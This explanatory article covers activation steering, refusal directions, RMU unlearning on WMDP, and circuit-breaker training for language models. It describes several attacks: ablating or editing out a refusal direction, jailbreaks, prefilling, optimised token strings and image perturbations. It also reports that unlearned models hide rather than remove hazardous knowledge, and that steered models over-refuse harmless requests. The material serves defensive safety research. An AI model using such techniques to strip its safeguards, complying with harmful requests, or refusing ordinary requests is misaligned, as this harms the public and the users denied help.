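# Steering a language model's internal states toward fixed reference representations

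## Activations, directions and the ways to pull them toward a reference

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. Most safety methods work on text. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, reward some answers and penalise others, or write rules into the prompt. A smaller family of methods, which researchers call steering, works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading and writing. These methods compare the activations with a fixed reference and pull them toward it, or keep them within a set distance of it. The reference may be a random vector, the activations of an unaltered copy of the model, a direction that represents safe behaviour, or an average over known safe examples.

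### Activations, the residual stream and projections

A transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. An activation, also called a hidden state or representation, is the list for one token at one layer. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, each activation has 1,600 numbers.

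A layer adds to the list it receives and does not replace it. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, write the update in two steps. Leaving out a rescaling operation, they are:

h_mid = h + Attention(h and the activations of earlier tokens)

h_next = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP is a small network that works on each token separately. Each adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, a term that papers on steering take from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token. This design makes steering convenient because whatever an experimenter adds to the stream at one layer is in the sum that every later layer reads, unless a later layer cancels it.

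One can picture an activation of 1,600 numbers as an arrow in 1,600-dimensional space. A direction is an arrow of length one that researchers take to stand for a concept or trait, such as honesty. The projection of an activation onto a direction is the length of its component along that direction. To compute it, one takes their dot product, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. In two dimensions, for example, the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) has length one because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, and the projection of the activation h = (1, 3) onto v is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.

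### How to find a direction

The usual recipe is the difference of means. Researchers collect two sets of texts that differ in the trait of interest, run the model on both, and record the activations at some layer. They average each set, subtract one average from the other, and divide the result by its own length:

d = μ₊ − μ₋,  v = d / ‖d‖

Here μ₊ is the mean activation where the trait is present and μ₋ is the mean where it is absent. If the means were (5, 7) and (2, 3), the difference would be (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, would give the direction (0.6, 0.8).

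Averaging removes much of what varies within both sets, such as topic and wording, but it leaves any other systematic difference between them, which is the recipe's weak point. For example, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) contrasted passages in which a coding model decides to cheat on its tests with passages in which it declines to. The declining passages also tended to come just before the model handed in its work, so the direction away from cheating points partly toward finishing the task, and steering along it has some of both effects.

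One can also find a direction by taking the main axis of variation among many paired differences, or by starting from a random vector and adjusting it by gradient descent until adding it makes the wanted completions more likely. Meek and colleagues also tried the second method and found the optimised vectors hard to interpret.

### The linear representation hypothesis

This arithmetic produces a direction for any two sets of texts. Whether that direction represents anything depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace the hypothesis in this form to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They counted 612 papers using the term by the end of 2025, 447 of them from that year. According to *The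 Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), most steering methods also assume that the size of the projection reflects the strength of the concept.

The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis holds that all features are directions, and the weak form holds that some are. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong form, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. Steering requires only that the feature it acts on is a direction in the model and layer being steered. Lee and colleagues object that papers often support this assumption with evidence from other features or layers. They argue that a claim of linearity is testable only if it specifies the model, layer, feature and data.

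A feature can be readable from the activations, meaning that a simple linear classifier can recover it, without the later layers using it to produce the output. The literature tends to conflate being readable with being used. Steering depends on the later layers using the feature, and the only way to establish that they do is to change the activation and see whether the behaviour changes.

Under the linear representation hypothesis, steering one concept can also shift others. Moving an activation along one concept's direction leaves its projection on another's unchanged only if the two directions are perpendicular, and a space of 1,600 dimensions has room for only 1,600 mutually perpendicular directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that the number of features a layer can hold grows exponentially with its number of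 neurons. If a model stores more features than the layer has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, and a push along one will shift others a little.

### Addition, floors and caps

In what follows, p denotes the projection of an activation h onto the direction v. Activation addition adds the same multiple s of v to every activation, regardless of p. A floor acts only when p is below a threshold τ, and adds just enough of v to raise p to τ. A cap acts only when p is above τ, and subtracts just enough of v to lower p to τ. Directional ablation subtracts the whole component along v. The table applies each rule to two activations, with v = (0.6, 0.8), s = 1 and τ = 4.

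| Operation | Rule | New projection | h = (1, 3), p = 3 | h = (3, 4), p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | h + s v | p + s | (1.6, 3.8), p = 4 | (3.6, 4.8), p = 6 |
| Floor | h + max(0, τ − p) v | max(p, τ) | (1.6, 3.8), p = 4 | unchanged |
| Cap | h − max(0, p − τ) v | min(p, τ) | unchanged | (2.4, 3.2), p = 4 |
| Ablation | h − p v | 0 | (−0.8, 0.6), p = 0 | (0, 0), p = 0 |

Addition and the floor have the same effect on (1, 3) because its gap to the threshold happens to equal the addition strength of 1. They differ on (3, 4), which is already above the threshold, so the floor doesn't change it, while addition raises its component along v to 6. None of the four rules changes the component perpendicular to v, which for (1, 3) stays at 1 after every edit in the table.

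Papers use different names for the same operation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), by Christina Lu and colleagues, introduced the term "activation capping" for a rule that keeps a projection at or above a minimum, which the table calls a floor. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, works through the same rule and confirms that it moves an activation whose projection is below the minimum exactly to the threshold. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) calls it a lower bound. Meek and colleagues use "cap" for an upper limit and "floor" for a lower one. The choice of name doesn't affect the mathematics, since a floor along v is the same operation as a cap along −v.

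The practical difference between addition and the threshold rules is larger. Dang and Ngo complain that addition needs careful tuning of s, because the typical length of an activation varies from layer to layer and the same push may be small for one layer and very large for another; ablation is all or nothing. Meek and colleagues give three reasons to prefer thresholds. The edits are smaller on average, so they are less likely to move the activation into a region it does not normally occupy. They apply to fewer tokens, so there are fewer chances of a side effect. They also bound the projection, which leaves a narrower range of states to check. These are reasons to expect less unintended damage, but how much less has to be measured in each case.

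### Where the methods came from

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced activation addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at one layer, multiplied the difference by a chosen coefficient, and added the result to the activations of a user's prompt. An opening that had led to insults now led to a declaration of love. The method needed only one pair of prompts and no training. A vector for the topic of weddings, added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, raised the share of outputs that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%. On OPT, an open model from Meta, a steering vector cut a toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised a measure of disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8.

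Later the same year, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) proposed a wider programme in *Representation Engineering*. They divided it into reading, which locates a concept in the activations, and control, which changes it. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, still uses that division. For control, Zou, Phan and colleagues tried addition, projection and a training method called low-rank representation adaptation. This method runs a frozen copy of the model and shifts the copy's activations along a contrast between two prompts. It then trains a small set of extra weights until the model's own activations come close to the shifted ones. After that, the model needs no intervention while it runs.

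The best-known direction is for refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed a difference of means at every layer and at each token position after the instruction. They kept the vector that worked best on a separate validation set. Adding it at its own layer made the models refuse harmless requests; one refused to list the benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. Ablating it at all layers made the models comply with harmful requests. They got the same effect by editing the weights so that no component writes along the direction. On a standard set of harmful requests, this edit raised the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the harmful output, from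 7.0% to 79.2% for Qwen 7B. For Llama-2 7B, the rate reached 79.9% without the model's default system prompt but only 22.6% with it, so the edit was not equally effective in every setting.

Later work confirms that one direction is often enough to control refusal but is a poor description of everything refusal involves. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two relevant findings. Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 whole cones of directions that can each produce or suppress refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal, and found that the activations can still mark a request as harmful after a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training) has suppressed the refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed directions for 11 sets of refusals and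 found them geometrically distinct, but steering along any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and over-refusal (refusing harmless ones).

### What serves as the reference, and when the method acts

The refusal experiments use a concept direction as the reference. Other methods use different references, and the choice affects how useful a match can be.

| Reference | What the method does with it | When it usually acts |
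|---|---|---|
| Random vector | Pulls activations on hazardous text toward an arbitrary point, so that later layers find nothing usable | Training |
| Frozen copy of the model | Keeps activations on harmless text close to the copy's, or drives activations on harmful text away from them | Training |
| Concept direction | Adds to the projection, or holds it above a floor or below a cap | While the model runs |
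| Prototype, the average over a set of examples | Pulls an activation toward the average of known safe states | Either |
| Interpretable feature | Sets one feature to a chosen value, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features | While the model runs |

A training method includes the distance between activation and reference in the loss, the quantity that training reduces, and so changes the weights. The reference is no longer needed after training, and anyone who receives the model also receives the change. An edit at run time leaves the weights unchanged, so the operator, or anyone else who holds the weights, can adjust it or switch it off. The boundary between the two is not sharp, because ablation can make the same subtraction at run time for each token or once by editing the weights.

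Run-time edits also differ in how much they depend on the current state. Meek and colleagues put plain addition at one end because it ignores the state. Some methods check the prompt once and then apply a fixed vector throughout the answer. Ablation removes an amount proportional to the current projection. Methods at the other end estimate the region where normal activations lie and move stray activations back toward it.

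### Why act on internal states at all

Researchers hoped that acting on internal states would generalise better than training on outputs. Training on outputs teaches a model what to write in the situations that the training data contain, and nobody can list every harmful request or every way to disguise one. But if many differently worded requests lead to the same internal state before a harmful answer, a method that acts on that state should also cover requests missing from the training data.

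There is some evidence for the premise. Zou and colleagues extracted a direction for truthfulness from three unrelated sources, some with as few as ten examples, and used it to pick answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Average accuracy across three sizes of Llama 2 was between 56.8% and 60.7%, depending on the source, compared with 32.3% for the standard way of scoring the model's answers. The refusal direction, extracted from one set of instructions, also worked on a separate benchmark of 100 harmful requests.

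Still, this is evidence that certain directions generalise, not that steering works better than training on outputs. Zou and colleagues warn that being able to read a concept may not be enough to control it. Lambert reports that fine-tuning on suitable text works better than activation steering for giving a model stable character traits. If safety training leaves refusal dependent on one direction, both defenders and attackers have a simple way to control it.

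The same questions therefore apply to every method in the family. Does it work on attacks and topics other than the ones its designers used? How much does it reduce ability and fluency, and how much does it increase over-refusal? Can an activation match the reference while the behaviour stays harmful? A floor constrains only one number, leaving the activation free in 1,599 other dimensions in GPT-2-XL. Does the reference keep its meaning? Researchers compute it from one model on one set of examples, and it may represent something else after further training or in a new kind of conversation.

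## Unlearning by pushing hazardous knowledge toward a random vector

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) uses a meaningless reference, a random vector that the developer draws once before training and never changes. Unlearning means trying to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned certain material. The surest way is to retrain the model from scratch without that material, but this costs too much for a large model, so researchers look for cheaper approximations.

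Early work on unlearning was mostly about privacy, such as deleting one person's records. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced RMU to remove knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer systems. Refusal training leaves such knowledge in the model, so a successful jailbreak exposes it. If the model had truly unlearned the material, even a successful jailbreak could not extract it.

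### What WMDP measures

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) tests for hazardous knowledge without publishing the most dangerous parts of it. Its questions cover facts that are precursors to, closely related to or part of the dangerous knowledge. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* describes 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four answer choices, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

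Experts removed every question they judged sensitive from the public set. Li and colleagues kept 122 of the removed biology questions private to check whether the public questions were a good proxy for them. Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This supports using the public questions as a proxy, at least in biology.

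A high WMDP score does not prove that a model is dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. Li and colleagues took a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge. Later work has mainly challenged this inference from low scores.

### The two-part loss

RMU fine-tunes the model on two kinds of text at once. Let h be the activation of a token at one chosen layer of the model in training, and h_frozen the activation of the same token in an unaltered copy. The loss is:

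L = L_forget + α L_retain

L_forget = average of ‖h − c u‖² over the tokens of hazardous text

L_retain = average of ‖h − h_frozen‖² over the tokens of ordinary text

Here u is the random vector scaled to length one, the constant c sets the target's length, and α weights the second term. The method therefore uses the point c u as the reference for hazardous text and the frozen copy as the reference for ordinary text.

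Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, which puts the target at (6, 8). A hazardous token with the activation (1, 3) has a squared distance of 5² + 5² = 50 from the target. If a change in the weights moves the activation to (5, 7), the distance term falls by 48, to 2. But suppose the same change also moves an ordinary token's activation from (2, 1) to (2.1, 0.8). The squared drift is only 0.05, yet with α = 1,200, the value Li and colleagues used for Zephyr-7B, it adds 60 to the loss. The total loss would rise by 12, so training would favor a different change, one that moves activations on hazardous text without disturbing the rest.

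The vector's direction is only partly random. The method draws each entry uniformly between 0 and 1 before scaling, so no entry is negative and any two draws point in broadly similar directions. In thousands of dimensions, the cosine between two draws is about 0.75, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

For hazardous text, Li and colleagues used the biology papers that the WMDP questions were based on and passages on offensive security from GitHub. They did not train on the questions, so the score could fall only if unlearning from ordinary prose carried over to multiple-choice questions. The retain set was Wikitext, a set of Wikipedia articles. They had also gathered harmless texts on biology and computing, but RMU worked better when the retain set was very different from the hazardous text, because training on closely related text might teach the model the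 hazardous material again. They left chemistry out of the unlearning because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

The loss depends only on the activations at one layer. Training changes only the MLP weights in that layer and the two before it, since Li and colleagues took the MLPs to be where the model encodes knowledge. Restricting training this way saves memory and leaves every layer after the chosen one with its original weights. They chose layer 7 for Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, and layer 15 for Yi-34B.

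### Why a meaningless target gets in the way

The later layers learned to process activations that vary from token to token and have norms within a certain range. After RMU, the activations they receive for hazardous text have a much larger norm and are nearly the same for every token. These activations have lost most of the information that distinguished one question from another, and the later layers did not learn to process what remains at that scale.

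Li and colleagues adopted the random target after first trying a more meaningful one. Their first release used contrastive unlearn tuning (CUT), which pushed activations on hazardous text toward a direction meant to represent a novice in the subject. Further experiments indicated that the benefit came from making the activations longer and that the novice direction contributed little. Replacing the novice direction with a random vector of the same length gave the same performance.

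Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) give a more formal account in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*. They assume that every hazardous token ends up with the activation c u plus a small random error. The model's next-token scores then centre on whatever the later layers compute from c u, which is the same for every question. They predicted that such a model would be less confident in its output, and tested this by running 3,260 WMDP questions through Zephyr-7B and recording the top score for each generated token. After RMU, the top scores were lower and more tightly bunched. The proof assumes that training has reached its target, so it explains how a successful run affects the output but not how close a real run gets to that target.

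The same reasoning accounts for RMU's resistance to one kind of attack. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for strings of tokens that make a model answer when appended to a prompt. The search broke the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but against the unlearned version it still produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing. They tested only two prompts, one from biology and one from cybersecurity. Dang and colleagues point out that the search uses gradients to estimate which token changes would help. When the activation hardly depends on the input, those gradients are close to zero and can't guide the search. The failure is therefore good evidence that RMU stops this attack, but only weakly suggests that the knowledge is gone.

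### The scores in 2024

Li and colleagues tested RMU on three open models. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to grade conversations.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B, after | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B, before | 75.3% | 49.7% | 72.6% | 7.65 |
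| Yi-34B, after | 30.7% | 29.0% | 70.6% | 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, before | 74.8% | 52.0% | 68.2% | 8.30 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, after | 34.0% | 30.8% | 67.1% | 8.17 |

Biology accuracy fell by 32 to 45 points, most of the way to chance, while MMLU accuracy fell by no more than two. The three older unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. Selective synaptic dampening, for example, lowered biology accuracy only to 50.2% and reduced MMLU accuracy to 40.7%.

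The losses on MMLU are concentrated in a few subjects, so the average understates them. On Zephyr-7B, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 25.9% in virology, which is chance, and from 65.0% to 45.0% in computer security. On Yi-34B, computer security fell from 84.0% to 46.0%. College biology fell less, from 68.1% to 63.2% on Zephyr-7B. RMU removed introductory knowledge that students and defenders need along with the hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues attribute this to the retain set, because training on general encyclopedia articles doesn't teach the model to separate ordinary virology from dangerous virology. They suggest that developers could give approved researchers the original model and everyone else the unlearned one.

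### Why the constant and the layer matter

The best constant c differs greatly between models. Li and colleagues set it to 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and to 300 for the other two. Dang and colleagues kept c at 6.5 on Zephyr-7B and varied the layer. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 but did little at layers 11 to 31.

Activations tend to grow as they pass through the network. In the early layers, activations on hazardous text were shorter than the target length of 6.5, and training stretched them until they approached the target. In the middle and later layers, they were already longer than 6.5 at the start. Their length did not change during training, and the forget loss did not converge. This is an empirical result that does not follow from the formula, because the squared distance penalises activations that are too long as well as those that are too short.

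Depth also matters because a push large enough to disrupt the network at an early layer may be too small to do so at a later one. When Dang and colleagues added the same disturbance to the activations of several unaltered models, the deeper layers passed on less of it.

Raising c aligned the activations on hazardous text more closely with u, until most of the cosines were near 1, and lowered WMDP accuracy further. But it also lowered MMLU accuracy significantly. Dang and colleagues therefore proposed Adaptive RMU, which replaces c with β times the length of the hazardous text's activation in the frozen model. At β = 5, the target is five times as long as the original activation at any layer.

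At layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, Adaptive RMU lowered accuracy to 23.7% on biology and 26.5% on cybersecurity, compared with 28.8% on both in the paper's own run of ordinary RMU. MMLU accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 56.8%. The gain was larger in the middle and later layers, where the adaptive version lowered average accuracy by a further 15.6% on biology and 9.6% on cybersecurity. A developer still has to find β by trial, but no longer has to search for a new constant at every layer. The loss has not transferred easily to other uses, and it failed when the developers of circuit breakers, the subject of the next section, tried it for their own purpose.

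### Hiding knowledge and removing it

A low score on a multiple-choice test does not show whether unlearning removed the facts or only hid them. Removal means the weights no longer hold the facts, as in a model never trained on the material, while hiding means the weights still hold them but something stops them from reaching the answer.

Li and colleagues saw this problem and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct answer from the activations. At every layer of the unlearned models, the probes did only slightly better than chance. The researchers concluded that RMU does more than superficially mask the knowledge, but they also acknowledged that, because training alters only three layers, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

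The concession seems to me the sounder reading of the evidence.

A model stores what it knows in its weights and computes new activations for each text. Probes read the activations, so if three altered layers scramble the activations on hazardous text, a probe will find little there, whether or not the weights of the other layers still hold the facts.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked inside models instead of relying on their scores. They used public checkpoints of models that had gone through unlearning on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. Each MLP neuron in these models adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires, so neurons can also serve as ready-made steering vectors. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in an unlearned model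 with the same neuron in the base model to find out how each family of unlearning methods lowers accuracy and whether the facts remain in the model.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives figures from the study. WMDP is usually scored by which of the letters A to D the model prefers, and some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, the level expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap also removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. A model that had lost the facts would be unlikely to do so. The other nine are harder to interpret, because failing this test doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

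The neurons suggested two ways of hiding. Four of the methods block the answer near the output:

- gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the hazardous text badly
- NPO and its variant SimNPO, which treat that text as a response to avoid
- TAR, whose designers wanted safeguards that survive later tampering

In these models, the answer seems to form partway through the layers, and the final layers suppress it. Training had increased the activity of certain neurons that fire on all kinds of text, typically by 3 to 50 times, but by up to several hundred times with TAR.

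The other way is what Shone and Dunlap call a "backdoor"-like mechanism. A backdoor is a trained behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. Here the trigger is cybersecurity text, and it disturbs the model's internal computation. The model works normally on other text. According to 凤凰网, the methods that looked most successful on the standard test worked this way. The comparison with a backdoor concerns only the mechanism and does not imply that the model is deliberately pretending not to know.

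From the answer rankings and neuron changes, Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge. Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, offers a reason removal would be difficult. Facts are spread across a model, and many neurons usually have to change before the model gets a fact wrong.

It is unclear how much of this applies to RMU, because the figures for gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR describe other methods. The report also lists K-FADE and CUT among the study's methods. CUT is the name of RMU's predecessor, and if the checkpoints come from that method, the study covers the method closest to RMU. The backdoor description, however, fits RMU by design, because RMU's loss rewards the model for detecting hazardous text, sending the activations to c u when it appears, and otherwise changing nothing.

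One analysis, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, states its conclusion in its title. Li and colleagues recovered some of the knowledge that RMU had suppressed in their original paper, and *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* did so in a later test. The available evidence suggests that RMU mostly hides the knowledge it targets.

Whether hiding hazardous knowledge is good enough depends on who has access to the model. Li and colleagues designed RMU for companies that keep their weights private and can apply it just before deploying a model. Users of such a model see only its output, so a reliable block on hazardous output is valuable to them and to the public. Once a developer publishes the weights, the block must also withstand people who can change them, and Li and colleagues say that RMU does not solve that problem.

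The standard tests still give the same score whether a method removes knowledge or hides it. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) likewise reports that models can appear to forget knowledge that can still be recovered. RMU remains a baseline for new methods. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that its method, UUE, reaches lower WMDP accuracy than RMU on Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B, with slightly higher MMLU. Lower multiple-choice accuracy alone doesn't show whether UUE removes more of the knowledge or hides it better.

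## Circuit breakers and representation rerouting

RMU pulls activations on hazardous text toward a chosen point. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed a training method that only pushes harmful activations away from where they were, without a chosen point to move them toward. They call the general idea circuit breaking and this version of it representation rerouting (RR). RR is meant to stop a model from completing any harmful answer, whatever the prompt, which is a wider aim than suppressing knowledge of a subject, as RMU does.

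The method is meant to address a weakness of refusal training. A model trained this way usually refuses in the first words of its reply, and if an attacker gets past those words, the model can still enter the internal states that produce harmful text. Adversarial training, which adds known attacks to the training data, tends to protect only against similar attacks. Zou and colleagues expected a model to pass through much the same states while writing a harmful answer, whichever attack led to it. If so, a developer needs examples of each kind of harmful output but no examples of attacks.

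### Harmful replies without their requests

Training uses two sets of text. For the circuit breaker set, Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and answers in many categories. They removed examples worded much like requests in HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests they planned to use for testing. The retain set, which holds text on which the model should not change, combines ordinary conversations from UltraChat with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

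Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed changes to the training data because it already refuses most harmful requests. When its input contains a harmful request followed by a harmful answer, the request may put the model into a refusal state, and training would then push it away from refusing. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests and kept the answers. Without a request to refuse, the model's activations should be closer to those of a successful attack. They also added examples of refusals to the retain set to preserve the model's existing refusal behavior.

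Changing the harmful examples lowered the average success rate across six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving refusals out of the retain set lowered it further, to 0.6%, but also reduced the model's general ability, so attack success alone is a poor basis for choosing between the versions.

### The rerouting loss

The loss has two terms, in which h and h_frozen mean the same as in RMU's loss:

L = c_s L_reroute + c_r L_retain

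L_reroute = ReLU(cos(h, h_frozen)) on harmful text

L_retain = ‖h − h_frozen‖ on harmless text

The cosine is the dot product of the two activations divided by the product of their lengths, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero.

Suppose the frozen copy's activation on a harmful token is (3, 4), which has length 5. Before training, the two models are identical, so the cosine similarity between their activations is 1. If training moves the trained model's activation to (4, 3), the cosine is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, and the loss has hardly fallen. At (−4, 3), the dot product is −12 + 12 = 0, so the activations are perpendicular and the loss is 0. Moving past perpendicular doesn't reduce the loss further. At (−3, −4), for example, the cosine is −1, but ReLU sets it to 0.

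The retain term measures the distance between an activation and its original value, so it constrains the activation's length as well as its direction. If the activation on a harmless token moved from (3, 4) to (6, 8), its cosine similarity with the original would still be 1, but the retain term would rise from 0 to 5.

The loss therefore keeps activations close to the frozen model's on harmless text and pushes them away from the frozen model's on harmful text, without specifying a safe target for them. An activation in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, so 4,095 mutually perpendicular directions satisfy the rerouting term equally well, and none was chosen for safety. Zou and colleagues suggest a refusal direction or the end-of-text token as possible targets, but leave both to future work. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) incorrectly describes circuit breakers as mapping inputs to a predefined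 refusal direction. Usually, the layers after the rerouting receive activations unlike any they learned to process, and the reply turns into meaningless text.

The weights of the two terms change during training. At step t of T, they are:

c_s = α (1 − t / 2T)

c_r = α t / 2T

For Llama-3, α was 10 and T was 150. The rerouting term starts with a weight of 10 and the retain term with a weight of 0. Halfway through training, the weights are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the end both are 5. Training therefore begins by disrupting harmful states with little constraint on side effects, then increasingly repairs the damage to the model's representations of harmless text.

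Training keeps the original weights fixed and adjusts low-rank adapters, which are small matrices whose outputs are added to those of the original weights. Zou and colleagues put adapters in every linear layer within transformer layers 0 through 20 and computed the rerouting term at layers 10 and 20. With 16 examples per step, training took 20 minutes on one GPU.

### Results in the original tests

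Zou and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B without any attack and under nine attacks they had not used in training. The table gives some of the attack success rates, followed by two measures of ability and one of over-refusal.

| | Mistral-7B, before | Mistral-7B, after | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Prompts that another model rewrites | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
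| Optimised string of tokens | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prefilled start of the answer | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Altered input embeddings | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Steering away from refusal | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten settings | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| MT-Bench | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Average of six knowledge and reasoning tests | 65.4% | 65.4% | 68.8% | 68.3% |
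| Refusals of harmless WildChat requests | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

The prefilling results best fit the reasoning behind the method. In this attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer, so the model cannot open with a refusal. Llama-3 completed 84.9% of such answers before rerouting and 3.3% after. Rewritten prompts were the most successful attack on the defended Mistral model, succeeding 23.3% of the time.

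For comparison, Zou and colleagues also tested a Mistral model whose developers had trained it against the optimised-string attack. That attack succeeded 7.8% of the time, slightly less often than against the rerouted model, but the rewritten prompts succeeded 59.9% of the time. The model's MT-Bench score was only 6.00.

"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" also introduces Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling representations. Its average attack success rate was 0.8%, and only the attack on input embeddings succeeded. Its MT-Bench score rose to 8.21. Because Cygnet combines several methods, we cannot tell from its results how much rerouting contributed.

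Later tests also found only a small loss of ability. In *AnchorRep* (2026), a new Llama-3 circuit breaker trained from the official recipe scored 0.18 below the undefended model on MT-Bench. Oddly, the released circuit breaker scored 0.76 above the undefended model (7.20 against 6.44). Llama-3 graded the answers, so these scores are not comparable with those in the table. Nobody has explained the difference between the two circuit breakers, but it means that tests of the released one may understate the loss of ability.

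The over-refusal rate depends much more on the test. Zou and colleagues used 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Few everyday requests look dangerous, so this test reveals little about how often a model refuses harmless requests that do. They counted both apologies and improbable text as refusals, because a model tends to write gibberish when its circuit breaker trips. By this measure, the defended Llama-3 refused 6.2% of requests, compared with 20.6% for Claude 3 Opus.

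In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested models on harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. The original Llama-3 complied with 92.0% of them and the released circuit breaker model with 52.4%. On XSTest, the released model complied about as often as the original, but its retain set included XSTest, so that result is weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar questions.

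### Images and agents

If a model accepts images, attackers can also make small changes to an image until the model answers a harmful question about it. Zou and colleagues applied rerouting to the language part of LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B and left its image encoder unchanged. On 133 harmful image-text pairs, the attack raised the original model's compliance from 77.4% to 91.0%. When a prompt told the original model to avoid harmful answers, compliance was 12.0% without the attack and 96.2% with it. With rerouting, compliance was 2.3% without the attack and 14.3% with it. The rerouted model scored within half a point of the original on two tests of ordinary image understanding.

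The agent test gave Llama-3 100 requests for harmful actions, such as sending a fraudulent email, and the functions it would need to carry them out. Circuit-breaker training reduced compliance from 58% to 8%, and from 82% to 14% when the model was forced to begin its reply with a function call, which works much like prefilling. The score on a standard test of function calling rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0.

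These tests suggest that the method can work on more than one kind of input. But both used new training examples from the domain being tested, so they don't show that circuit breakers trained only on chat text would also protect agents.

### The choice of target and the limits of transfer

Zou and colleagues compared their rerouting loss with several that steer toward a fixed target. On Llama-3, training with RMU's loss failed to converge. On Mistral it converged and gave a lower average attack success rate than rerouting (2.8% against 7.0%), but also a lower MT-Bench score (7.1 against 7.5). A fixed target might still work on Llama-3, since Zou and colleagues note that RMU's loss needs extensive tuning.

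Another variant used a new random vector at every step. Training failed when the vector's entries were centred on zero but worked when they were all positive, though the average attack success rate on Llama-3 was then 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for rerouting. Positive vectors probably work because they all point in broadly similar directions, which gives training a consistent target on average, whereas vectors centred on zero cancel out.

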